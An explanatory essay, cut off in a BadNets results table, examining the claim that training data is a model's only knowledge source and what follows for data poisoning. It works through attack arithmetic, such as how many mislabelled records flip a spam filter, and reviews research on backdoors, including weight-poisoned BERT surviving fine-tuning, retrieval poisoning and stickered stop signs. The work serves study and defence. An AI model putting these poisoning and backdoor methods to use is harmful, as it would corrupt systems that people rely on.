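# Training data as a model's only source of knowledge, and what that means for security

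## The claim that a model knows only its data

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. In an ordinary program, programmers write the instructions the computer follows, so someone who wants to know why it did something can, with patience, find the lines responsible. In machine learning, programmers write a general procedure for finding patterns and run it on a collection of examples. This produces a second program, called a model, whose behaviour nobody has written down. Most systems that recognise faces, filter email or hold a conversation now contain such models.

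*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes the traditional approach to detecting network intrusions, in which an expert writes rules for what normal traffic and an intrusion look like. Such rules often miss new kinds of intrusion, so researchers proposed training detectors on recorded traffic instead. The trained detectors could catch intrusions that no expert had described, but they also gave adversaries a new way to attack. Someone who could get the right traffic into the recordings could "mis-train" the detector. Attackers of ordinary software usually look for a mistake in the code, but a mis-trained detector can fail even if its code has no mistakes.

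### Alice, Bob and the door

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report written for policymakers at Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a hypothetical face-recognition system that should admit Alice and reject Bob. This example illustrates most of the vocabulary. To build the system, somebody collects photographs of faces and notes whose face is in each one. The collection is the *training data*, or dataset. One photograph with its note is a *record*, and the note is the record's *label*. Not all data have labels written by a person. A language model learns mostly from plain text, where a record is a document and the text itself supplies the words to predict.

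*Training* is the search for the model that fits the records best. Barreno and colleagues give the standard form for labelled data:

f* = arg min Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), over all f in F

Each xᵢ is a photograph and yᵢ is its label. F is the set of candidate models that the builder allows, and ℓ, the loss, penalizes each answer that differs from the label. Training picks the candidate f* with the smallest total penalty. The sum runs only over the records, so it has no term for who Alice really is. If a photograph of Bob is labeled "Alice", any candidate that answers "Bob" receives a penalty. People who speak of a model's *knowledge* mean the patterns that this search produces.

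*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training records to change what the model learns. In Comiter's example, the attacker replaces some pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob but keeps the "Alice" labels. The trained system then identifies Bob as Alice and lets him in, although nobody has tampered with the lock or the recognition software.

An *input attack* leaves training alone and manipulates what the finished model is shown. Bob might come to the door in spectacles whose pattern he has worked out in advance to confuse it. Comiter's favourite case is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which the model in a self-driving car reads as a green light. (The real cases are a shade less theatrical: Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, mention stop signs that models took for speed-limit signs.)

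A *backdoor* is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the *trigger*. In the door example, suppose the attacker plants photographs of several different people, all wearing the same unusual hat and all labelled "Alice". The door may then treat everyone correctly for months, until someone arrives wearing the hat. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and what the model sees later. They add that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, since otherwise the owners would see the system misbehave and discover the backdoor.

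Other researchers use different terms for much the same things. Vassilev and colleagues call input attacks "evasion" and the trigger a "backdoor pattern". Barreno and colleagues divide attacks into "causative" ones, which influence training, and "exploratory" ones, which do not.

Whether any of this matters for a given door depends on its *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and of what the defender relies on. Vassilev and colleagues sort the attacker's aims into making a system unusable, making it give the wrong output, and extracting private information from it. The attacker's knowledge can range from a full view of the data and the model to almost none. The capabilities they list include control over training records, labels, source code and the model itself. In Bob's case, he might want the door to make one particular mistake, be able to get photographs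 into the collection but not edit the code, and have never seen the model. The owner might rely on every picture labelled "Alice" being a picture of Alice. That assumption is the easiest part to leave out, because she probably never decided to rely on it.

### The argument of 2019

In Comiter's account, a learning algorithm goes through many examples of a thing, extracts what they have in common and stores the result in the model. For a stop sign, this might be large areas of red and the shapes of four letters. Comiter observes that in "many if not most" applications, learning uses no outside knowledge, meaning information about the task that reaches the model or its builders from anywhere other than the training data. He concludes that the dataset is "the model's only source of knowledge". If so, an attacker who corrupts the dataset compromises the model. The attacker can stop it from learning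 a pattern it needs or install a backdoor for later.

The claim relies heavily on a comparison with people. Comiter says that someone who has never seen a stop sign covered in graffiti will still recognise one because she has the concept of a sign. The model has only a link between certain patterns and a label. Similarly, a human guard who has met Alice will suspect a mistake if he finds a picture of Bob filed under her name, but a model trained from scratch on that file has no other information about Alice that could reveal the mistake.

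For a system like the door, this claim seems right. An algorithm cannot work out from first principles which name belongs to a face, so it has to learn this from the labels, the only source available.

The argument is one part of a wider diagnosis. Comiter lists three characteristics of machine learning that expose it to attack:

1. The patterns that models learn are brittle. They work well on data like the training data and are easy to disrupt.
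2. Models depend solely on data, which gives an attacker a main channel for corrupting them.
3. The best-performing algorithms are opaque, so that auditing a model is difficult and perhaps impossible.

Input attacks mainly exploit brittleness, which would remain even if every record were true. Comiter states that a system with an uncorrupted dataset is still open to them. Poisoning is possible because the model depends on data, and it lasts because the model is opaque. If the owner could read a rule in the model such as "anyone in this hat is Alice", she could delete it, but the neural networks behind most current systems contain no such readable rule. Comiter notes that more legible methods exist, such as decision trees, but that they generally perform worse. He concludes that an operator may be unable to tell whether an opaque model is under attack or just performing badly.

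The premise covers "many if not most" applications, but in the second characteristic on the list, Comiter describes models in general as having "no baseline knowledge" and depending "wholly" on the data they see. He is more careful in his fifth footnote, where he allows that production systems may contain a good amount of human engineering and guard rails. He places them on a spectrum from "learned" systems, which depend fully on data, to "designed" ones, which rely heavily on features that people specified by hand. He gives two reasons for not taking much comfort from this. Systems near the designed end may still be vulnerable, and many if not most systems will rely heavily on learning anyway because it has been so successful, often capturing relations that no human designer could have specified.

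The second reason has held up. The first is weaker than it looks, at least as a point about poisoning, because his only example is input attacks, which need no access to the training data. So the footnote leaves open how far toward the designed end poisoning can work. If the door also has a hand-written rule that keeps it shut after midnight, no photograph, however it is labeled, can change that rule.

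Barreno and colleagues had already put the same spectrum into a formula. They add a term to the sum that training minimises:

f* = arg min { Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f) }

J(f) is a penalty on candidate models that are too complex or that seem unlikely before anyone has looked at the data, and it is one place where an expert can write in what she already believes about the task. The number λ sets how heavily that belief counts against the records. With a larger λ an attacker's records have less pull, but so do the honest ones, and the model adapts less well to whatever is new in the data. With a smaller λ it learns more from the data and becomes easier to mislead. They describe their thoughts on defence as speculative and leave the testing to others. Still, the formula makes it plain that dependence on data comes in degrees, and that builders have had some say in the degree all along. (They have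 more say now that so many start from a pretrained model, which brings in patterns from data that somebody else collected.)

### An older worry

The idea that Comiter explained to policymakers is much older than his report. In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant extended his mathematical theory of learning to cover examples containing errors that an adversary may have chosen. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which Kearns and Li first presented in 1988, asks how high the rate of such errors can go before no algorithm can learn. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and can see the learner's internal state. Their examples of where errors come from are a faulty teacher and unreliable transmission equipment, not deliberate attacks. They assumed the worst case because they did not trust real errors to follow a predictable pattern.

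Barreno and colleagues brought the question into computer security in 2006. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to the same year, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and say that attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. In the 2008 attack, described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a widely available learned filter, useless with access to only 1% of its training messages.

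The premise now appears in official guidance. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, argues that because models learn their decision logic from data, an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic. The wording is close to Comiter's, but the guidance has no footnote about a spectrum.

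### Three claims in one

The argument contains at least three claims, though it is short enough to be mistaken for one. Someone could accept any one of them while doubting the others.

One claim is that the training data is the only source of what the model knows. Whether this is true is a factual question, and the answer differs from system to system. Finding another source doesn't settle much by itself, because the outside knowledge has to be relevant to what is being attacked. The midnight rule is a good rule that comes from outside the data, but it contains no information about Alice's face, so Bob can avoid it by coming at noon.

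Another is that control over the data is enough for an attacker to get his way. Here "control" hides a quantity. Hardly any attacker can write the whole dataset, and most could hope for a sliver of it. A single picture of Bob among a thousand of Alice adds one small penalty to a long sum, and the search may well settle on a model that pays it and keeps Bob out. So the claim needs numbers before anyone can judge it: how many false records, among how many true ones, and to what end. The 1% that sufficed against SpamBayes suggests that the sliver can be thin, though that is one filter, and wrecking a filter is a different aim from getting one man through one door. (The claim is about what suffices. Comiter himself points out that an attacker may instead interfere with the learning algorithm or swap the finished model for another.)

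The last claim is that the model cannot notice false labels. Taken literally, this follows from the formula, which treats a false label as one more target to fit and has nothing to check it against. But people tend to overstate the claim as "nobody can notice". Comiter's reasons for pessimism about people are practical: datasets routinely run to millions of records, and many of those come from public sources. A person with a second source of information has a better chance of noticing than the model does. Barreno and colleagues suggest keeping a special test set of known intrusions and running the detector on it after training, because a detector that misses unusually many of them may have been tampered with. For the door camera, the equivalent test would be to ask Bob to stand in front of it. That would probably expose the swapped photographs within a minute, but it would expose the hat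 only if Bob happened to be wearing it.

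## What enters a model besides its training data

Besides supplying a dataset, a model's builders choose a network design and a training objective. They may also write rules by hand, pay people to label records, start from a model that someone else trained, use a compiler to check the model's work, or connect the finished system to a search engine. So the statement that a model has only one source of knowledge is literally false for nearly every system in use. Whether an extra source helps the defender depends on whether it contains a fact that could contradict a false record, and on who can change it.

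### What the builder assumes

Every learning algorithm contains assumptions, because it could not learn without them. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, makes this precise. Suppose the camera at Alice's door could take only ten different pictures, and the builder has labelled seven of them. Each of the other three could show Alice or Bob, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to complete the labels. Each unseen picture shows Alice in four of these completions and Bob in the other four, so whichever answer an algorithm gives is right in half of them. Averaged over all the completions, every algorithm therefore scores 50% on the unseen pictures, the same as tossing a coin. The same argument applies to n unseen pictures, which have 2ⁿ completions.

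To do better than the coin, the builder has to treat some completions as more likely than others. Pictures of one person tend to resemble each other, so it makes sense to favour completions that give similar pictures the same label. Convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, also have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related. They apply the same small filters across the whole picture, each covering one patch of neighbouring pixels at a time.

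The assumption that neighbouring pixels are closely related is real knowledge about the world that didn't come from the dataset, but it contains no information about names. If an attacker swaps the names "Alice" and "Bob" on every record, the pictures and the relations between their pixels stay the same, and the network learns the swapped names as easily as it would have learned the true ones. A door meant to open for Alice then opens for Bob instead.

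An assumption about similarity is more useful when only a few labels are false. If three of a thousand pictures of Alice are labeled "Bob", the assumption will probably lead the model to ignore those three. But the assumption only lets the model use the other 997 pictures, which are correctly labeled, as evidence against them.

Hand-designed features and rules can add more specific knowledge about the task. For example, a builder who knows that hats don't identify people might crop every photograph to the face before training. This would defeat the hat backdoor even if she didn't know that anyone had planned one, but it wouldn't help against photographs of Bob's bare face labelled "Alice".

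The objective is the penalty that training tries to keep small. A builder who thinks that admitting a stranger is worse than keeping Alice waiting can penalize the first mistake ten times as heavily, and her door will then be less likely to open for doubtful faces. This gives the model information about what the builder wants, but not about what Alice looks like. A language model is usually trained to predict the next word of a document, and a correct prediction counts the same whether the document is true or false.

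The network design, the rules and the objective are in the builder's code. To change them, an attacker needs a break-in, a dishonest employee or a compromised software library, and can't do it just by publishing a web page.

Human labels are harder to classify because they are part of the training data, yet the knowledge in them comes from people. A receptionist who has worked with Alice for years could label the photographs correctly. But her knowledge reaches the model only as words in a file, and anyone who can edit the file can replace it. Something similar happens in *post-training*, the later stages that shape a language model into an assistant, when people rate the model's answers. A rater can mark down a false answer only if she knows it is false and someone asks the question that produces it. Raters, whoever manages their files, and customers whose feedback a company trains on can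 all write to this source of knowledge.

### Taking the text away

If a language model gets its knowledge from text, then removing the text on one subject should leave it ignorant of roughly that subject alone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a harmless stand-in for biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion *parameters*, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. One model learned from the full collection of about 410 million web documents and a smaller, final portion richer in academic and instructional text. For the filtered models, the team first removed every web document that contained at least two entries from a list of some 6,000 technical terms, which was 8.42% of the web documents. In a companion post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the team explains that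 the models differed only in their dataset, so they feel able to attribute any missing knowledge to the missing text.

The standard test for this subject is multiple choice with four options, so guessing at random should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models about 34%. In a harder format, where the model has to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had little effect on general knowledge. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 45.7% and one of the filtered models 44.7%.

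The filter might also have removed practice in answering exam questions, which would have produced a similar gap on its own. To check, the team gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the biology questions, so the gap stayed the same.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports an even sharper effect with medicine. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical *tokens*, the words and pieces of words from which a language model learns, rather than whole documents. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. A model trained on the unfiltered text could predict medical writing equally well with about 1/7,000 of the computing power.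 Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, with a corresponding figure of about 1/30, probably because models can pick up a subject from scraps of text. They note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrase in English documents.

These experiments are strong evidence that specific factual knowledge comes from specific text. They provide less evidence about other things a model might learn. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but much less well for tendencies such as toxic language.

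Filtering experiments show only what happens when true records are absent, and false records might act differently. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite biology papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. They expected the errors to lower the models' scores further, but the false papers often raised the scores of filtered models. The team guesses that biology-related text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test, and that errors introduced separately into each document did not form one coherent false belief. Controlling the records therefore did not guarantee the experimenters the model they wanted. But their experiment differed from a typical attack, because an attacker usually wants one particular mistake and can make all his records agree on it.

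### Counting the documents

Researchers can also study this dependence without changing the dataset, by counting relevant documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions, such as where the poet Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

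Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them did best on the rarest facts, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without the documents that supported a sample of questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many supporting documents, though part of the drop may have come from removing about 30% of the dataset and shortening training by as much. The counts of supporting documents are also rough. In a hand check of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

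*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) improved on the counting. It used nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is entirely public, and searched the 97 million documents in that text for the answers to two standard sets of questions. A second language model then checked whether each passage answered the question or only contained the right words. For models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than fifty documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such rise, but they answered almost nothing correctly. One of the 1.9-billion-parameter models gave the exact answer to 19.6% of the questions in one set and 11.4% in the other when the search found a supporting document, and to only 0.8% and 1.5% when it found none.

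So the number of documents matters, and so does the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tried to put both into one formula. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how much of each reference was real. For 16 models from four families, they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The letters α, β and γ stand for constants that they estimated from the results. Because of the logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, at least in the middle of the range. The two quantities accounted for 60% of the variation in quality. That is a lot for two numbers, but it is a correlation, and S measures how much scholars have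 published on a topic, which is only a stand-in for what was in the training data.

A larger model has the capacity to retain rarer facts, but its extra parameters contain no facts until it is trained. *LMEnt* (2025) suggests that how often a fact appears in the training data does not fully determine whether a model learns or forgets it, and that when the fact first appears in training may also matter.

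### Documents supplied at run time

Many deployed systems use *retrieval*, in which a search program finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This is the clearest exception to the premise that training data is a model's only source of knowledge, because retrieval supplies knowledge after training has ended.

Text in the prompt can supply enough missing knowledge to undo a filter on the training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models scored near chance without the abstract but close to the unfiltered model with it, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them when supplied. Gu and colleagues saw the same thing with ordinary questions. On questions from one set whose answers were missing from its training text, the model got 1.5% right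 unaided and 55.4% right with a suitable passage in the prompt. With a passage, it got 67.2% right on questions whose answers did appear in its training text, so what a model already knows seems to help it use what it reads.

A retrieved document can contradict something false that a model learned in training. If a poisoned dataset taught the model that Dante was born in Spain, an encyclopedia article in the prompt gives it the correct answer to copy. But the search program may fetch the wrong document. Gu and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant passage to a prompt with no other passages lowered one model's accuracy from 22.6% to 19.4%. The model scored 49.2% with the right passage alone, but 37.8% when four irrelevant passages followed it. These are small models, and stronger ones may be less affected by irrelevant passages.

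Anyone who can edit the documents can write to this source. Perhaps only a few employees can edit a company's internal handbook, but anyone with a website can add to the open web, and largely the same people can write to a pretraining dataset. An attacker who plants a false page for the search program to find is carrying out an input attack, and may need only one page.

### Knowledge from an earlier dataset

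Comiter's remark that models have no baseline knowledge is right about the door, which its builder trained from scratch. Many builders of language systems, however, start with a model that has already been through *pretraining*, a large first stage of training on mostly web text. They then *fine-tune* it, which means they continue the training on a smaller set of records for their own task. A spam filter built this way contains patterns from a vast amount of writing by banks, pharmacies and many others before it processes any labelled emails.

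What a model learns in pretraining is hard to remove afterward. Rathi and Radford argue that pretraining gives a model its capabilities and that post-training mostly brings them out in a usable form. Consistent with this, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a post-training method meant to scramble a model's processing of a chosen subject, to suppress hazardous biology in their unfiltered model. It worked until they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same text taught the filtered models nothing about the subject, so the knowledge had evidently been in the unfiltered model's weights all along.

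What a model learned in pretraining can conflict with a false record in its fine-tuning data. If a record places Florence in Spain, a pretrained model will probably rate the sentence as unlikely, so the record will start with a large penalty. A model with random starting weights would rate a true sentence about Florence as just as unlikely. Training then adjusts the pretrained model's weights to shrink the penalty. Unless someone checks which records start with surprising penalties, the conflict disappears unnoticed, and the model ends up rating the false sentence as likely, or at least more likely than before.

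The baseline itself came from an earlier dataset that the builder of the spam filter did not collect and has probably never seen. She therefore relies on everyone who could change the pretraining text and on whoever published the weights.

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed that a model's publisher could plant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. They tampered with the weights of BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, and then fine-tuned it on clean records, as an unsuspecting user would, to judge whether film reviews were favourable. When the backdoor's trigger was present, the model labelled every unfavourable test sentence as favourable, a mistake an untampered model made with 4.2% of them. On ordinary sentences, the tampered model was 92.3% accurate and the clean one 92.9%, a difference few users would notice. The attack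 still worked when the attackers tuned it on reviews from a different website, without access to the user's own records.

For the user in this experiment, the claim that her dataset is the model's only source of knowledge is plainly wrong, and the error does her no good. Every record she supplied was honest. (Kurita and colleagues changed the weights directly, so their result doesn't tell us how many false documents in the pretraining text would have had the same effect.)

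### Compilers and proof checkers

Some outside knowledge comes from software rather than from people or documents. A *compiler* translates source code into a form a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the programming language's rules. A *proof checker* accepts a formal mathematical proof only if each step follows from the ones before it. Builders can use either in *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which the model makes attempts and is rewarded for good ones.

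For code, a round of training goes roughly as follows. The model receives a programming problem x and writes a candidate program y. The compiler tries to translate it, and if that succeeds, a set of tests runs the program and compares its output with the expected output. The result becomes a number r(x, y), perhaps 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then adjusts the weights so that programs with high rewards become more likely, which in the long run means making the expected reward

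E[r(x, y)]

as large as possible. In the formula for learning from labelled records, the correct answer yᵢ came from the record. Here y is the model's own attempt, and a calculation decides whether it is any good.

Reinforcement learning with a compiler can teach a model things that its training data doesn't, and this helps the defender because no one can change the rules of a programming language by posting on a forum. Suppose hundreds of web pages recommend a command that doesn't exist in the language. A model trained on them will use the command, the compiler will reject the program, and the reward will be zero. After enough failures, the model should stop using the command, however many pages recommend it.

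A check helps only with the properties it tests. A compiler confirms that a program follows the rules of the language, and tests confirm that it gives the right output for the inputs someone thought to try. A program that passes every test and also accepts a secret password therefore earns the full reward. A proof checker can guarantee that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. The check also applies only to what the model produces during training, so a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the practice problems never reduces the model's reward.

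A well-known compiler would be hard for attackers to alter, since its maintainers control the code and many people would notice if it malfunctioned. The tests are an easier target, because builders who need many practice problems may collect them, along with their tests, from public code collections. A false test is then another false record, and training rewards the model for satisfying it.

### Five systems from learned to designed

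The table places five kinds of system on Comiter's spectrum from "learned" to "designed". Their placement is a matter of judgement, particularly in the middle, because pretrained weights and retrieved documents fit neither end. They come from outside the builder's dataset, but the builder didn't design them.

| System | What it learns from the builder's records | What comes from elsewhere | What a false record leaves alone |
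|---|---|---|---|
| Face-recognition door, trained from scratch | Which face goes with which name | Network design, cropping of photographs | Almost nothing that matters to Alice |
| Spam filter, fine-tuned from a pretrained model | Which emails count as spam | General patterns of language, from earlier data | Much of the inherited knowledge, false parts included |
| Language assistant with retrieval | How to answer, from examples and ratings | Facts from pretraining, documents fetched for each question | The text of the fetched documents |
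| Code-writing model, trained against a compiler and tests | Which problems to practise on | Pretrained knowledge of code, rules of the language | Whether a program compiles |
| Payment-fraud detector with a learned score and fixed limits | How suspicious a payment looks | Limits and blocking rules that staff wrote | The limits and the rules |

A system's place in the table is a poor guide to its safety against a particular attack. The fraud detector is the most designed of the five systems. If its rules block every payment above $10,000 until a member of staff approves it, an attacker who poisons the learned score still cannot get $50,000 through in a single payment. But he can send six payments of a little under $9,000, and if no rule covers that, only the poisoned score can stop him.

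## How false records become model behaviour

The training objective has no term for whether a record is true, so a false record counts towards the penalty like any other. For a neural network, where the search is for a list of parameters θ, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write the objective as an average over n records:

θ* = arg min (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ), over all θ

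If an attacker adds k false records, the average becomes

1/(n + k) × [Σ ℓ over the n true records + Σ ℓ over the k false ones]

Someone who knew which records were false could drop the second sum, but the training program has only a list of n + k records that doesn't mark the false ones, so it minimises the whole expression.

The search goes in small steps. At each step, the program takes a random handful of records, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the penalty on them, and makes that change. Turner and colleagues point out that, with the usual penalties, the records the model gets wrong have the most effect on each step. A false record often contradicts what the model has learned from the others, so at first it may have more effect than a typical true one.

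### Outvoting a word

A very simple spam filter is enough to show the arithmetic. For each word, the filter estimates the probability p that a message containing the word is spam, and it blocks the message if p is at least 0.5. Let y be 1 for a message labelled "spam" and 0 for one labelled "not spam", and let the penalty be (p − y)². Suppose that 40 clean messages, meaning messages the attacker had no hand in, contain the word "refinance", and that 38 of them are spam. The average penalty is

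[38(p − 1)² + 2p²] / 40

which is smallest at p = 38/40 = 0.95. For this filter, then, minimising the average penalty just means taking the share of messages that are spam.

An attacker who wants to sell refinancing by email adds false records, each containing the word and the label "not spam". After 36 of them, p is 38/76, or 0.5. After 37, it is 38/77, or about 0.494, and the filter lets the word through.

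The word "winner" appears in 4,000 clean messages, of which 3,800 are spam. The estimate is again 0.95, but the attacker now needs 3,601 false records to overturn it. For either word, he needs one more false record than the margin by which spam outnumbers other mail, which is 38 − 2 = 36 for "refinance" and 3,800 − 200 = 3,600 for "winner". The two estimates alone don't show that overturning the one for "winner" takes about a hundred times as many false records.

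If the attacker invents a word, he has no clean messages containing it to outnumber. The filter has no estimate for the word until his record arrives, and a single message labelled "not spam" then sets p, the estimated probability that a message containing the word is spam, to 0.

For models with many parameters, nobody can read the effect of a record off a fraction like this. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use a classic result from statistics to estimate how the parameters would change if one record were missing, without retraining the model. With the sign reversed, it estimates the effect of adding one:

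change in θ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹g

The vector g describes how the penalty on the new record changes as the parameters change. H is the average curvature of the penalty on the existing records, which measures how quickly their fit gets worse as the parameters move away from their best values. For "refinance", g is 1.9, H is 2 and n is 40, so the formula predicts that one false record lowers p by about 0.024. The true drop, from 38/40 to 38/41, is about 0.023. For the invented word H is zero, because no existing record penalises any value of p, and the formula breaks down in a division by zero. (It also assumes a smooth penalty with a single lowest point, one of the standard assumptions that *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) lists. Neural networks don't generally satisfy it.)

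Now suppose the builder has outside knowledge. From long experience with junk mail, she sets each word's starting counts as though 200 earlier messages had contained it, 190 of them spam. The attacker targeting "refinance" then needs 217 false records to push the word's spam share, (38 + 190)/(40 + 200 + k), below 0.5.

| Word | Clean messages | Spam among them | False records needed | With outside knowledge worth 200 messages |
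|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refinance" | 40 | 38 | 37 | 217 |
| "winner" | 4,000 | 3,800 | 3,601 | 3,781 |
| An invented word | 0 | 0 | 1 | 181 |

The outside knowledge adds 180 to the number of false records needed in every row. This makes little difference for "winner", where the records already supplied plenty of evidence, but a large difference for the invented word. The drawback is that when a new colleague with an unusual surname joins the company, the filter treats her name as a sign of spam until 181 honest messages have contained it. Barreno and colleagues expressed this trade-off with λ.

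So the number of false records an attacker needs depends on how much of the training data contradicts them. A larger dataset makes the attack harder only if it contains more of this contrary evidence. Someone planting a backdoor can choose the trigger, and will choose one that doesn't appear in the clean data.

### From one word to a theory

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove something similar for a family of models that includes linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of an input to reach a decision. Suppose the clean inputs use only some of the features available to the model. Training on clean data then says nothing about the weights on the unused features, so an attacker can pick a trigger that activates one of them. False records in a quantity on the order of

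(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε

are enough. VC measures how rich the set of candidate models is, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker can tolerate failure, and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The number of clean records doesn't appear. With enough clean data, the false records can therefore become a vanishingly small share of the dataset and still work. (The answer is more than the single record of the spam example because the trigger has to work across many different inputs.)

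Manoj and Blum call the room for such additions *memorization capacity*. It is roughly the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which the model could assign any labels while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly. According to *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), which restates the result, a capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once, and a capacity of zero rules out a backdoor of the kind the theory describes.

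A trigger can work even if the clean data contain some information about it. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that, among triggers of a given size, the most successful one moves inputs in the direction in which clean data become sparse fastest.

In theory, outside knowledge can also help a learner detect false records. In Manoj and Blum's attack, the learner accepts any candidate model that fits all the records. A learner that knows in advance how clearly the two classes should separate can also require that separation. If the trigger is small compared with the separation and there are enough false records, no model meets both requirements, and the learner's failure to find one is a warning that some records may be false.

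The spam filter is only an illustration, and none of this proves anything about a large neural network. The filter keeps a separate estimate for every word, whereas a network uses the same parameters for many inputs and learns its own features during training. In a network, false records can therefore affect the output for inputs that look unrelated to them, and true records can protect against this even for inputs they never mention.

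### Three aims

An attacker may want to make the model worse in general, cause errors on particular inputs, or plant a backdoor. The spam filter example offers a rough comparison of how difficult these attacks are.

*General degradation* means pushing many estimates in the wrong direction, most of them against plenty of contrary evidence. But one email can contain hundreds of words, so a single false record can shift the estimates for all of them. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) treats the attack as one optimisation problem nested inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training, and the outer one is to find the false records that give the trained model the largest penalty on clean test data.

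Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this on spam filters that each learned from 100 emails. An attacker who knew everything about the system and controlled 15% of the training data raised the error rate to as much as 30% for two linear filters and 25% for a small neural network. On handwritten digits, where a linear classifier learned from 1,000 images, adding fewer than 6% false records almost doubled its error rate. Ten false images among 1,000 raised a linear classifier's error rate from 2% to 4.3%, but barely affected a convolutional network with over 450,000 parameters. The researchers call this a proof of concept and say that they haven't tested deep networks thoroughly. A plausible reason for the difference, offered by Turner and colleagues, is that a flexible model can memorise a few odd records without getting anything else wrong.

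General degradation is also hard to hide, because the owner can see the error rate rise. A *targeted error* leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. In another digit experiment, Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to make a model misread eights as threes. Making fewer than 4% of the records false raised the error rate on eights from about 20% to about 50%, with only a slight effect on threes. Nelson and colleagues also described a focused version of their spam-filter attack, which stopped victims from receiving specific messages.

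In the simple filter, a targeted attacker would look for the rarest word in the message he wants to block. If a competitor's product name appears in four messages, none of them spam, then five more messages that contain it and are labelled "spam" would raise its estimated spam probability to 5/9. He could get those labels by sending people junk mail that mentions the product, because they would correctly mark the mail as spam.

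In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker uses an invented word as the trigger instead of an existing one. A spammer can easily put the trigger in later inputs because he writes the emails. In a real filter, the trigger would have to outweigh everything else in the message. Researchers usually measure the *attack success rate*, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. They normally leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, since the model would be right to put them there.

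### The stop signs of 2017

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the experiments that introduced backdoors in neural networks. In its scenario, a customer who can't afford to train a network pays someone else to do it. She specifies the network's design and tests the trained network on images she has kept back. A dishonest trainer therefore has to hide a second behaviour in the network without changing its design or lowering its score on her test.

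The main experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied some of the images, added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each copied sign, and labelled the stop signs among these copies as speed-limit signs. The sticker was a yellow square in one version of the attack, a picture of a bomb in another and a picture of a flower in the third.

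| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
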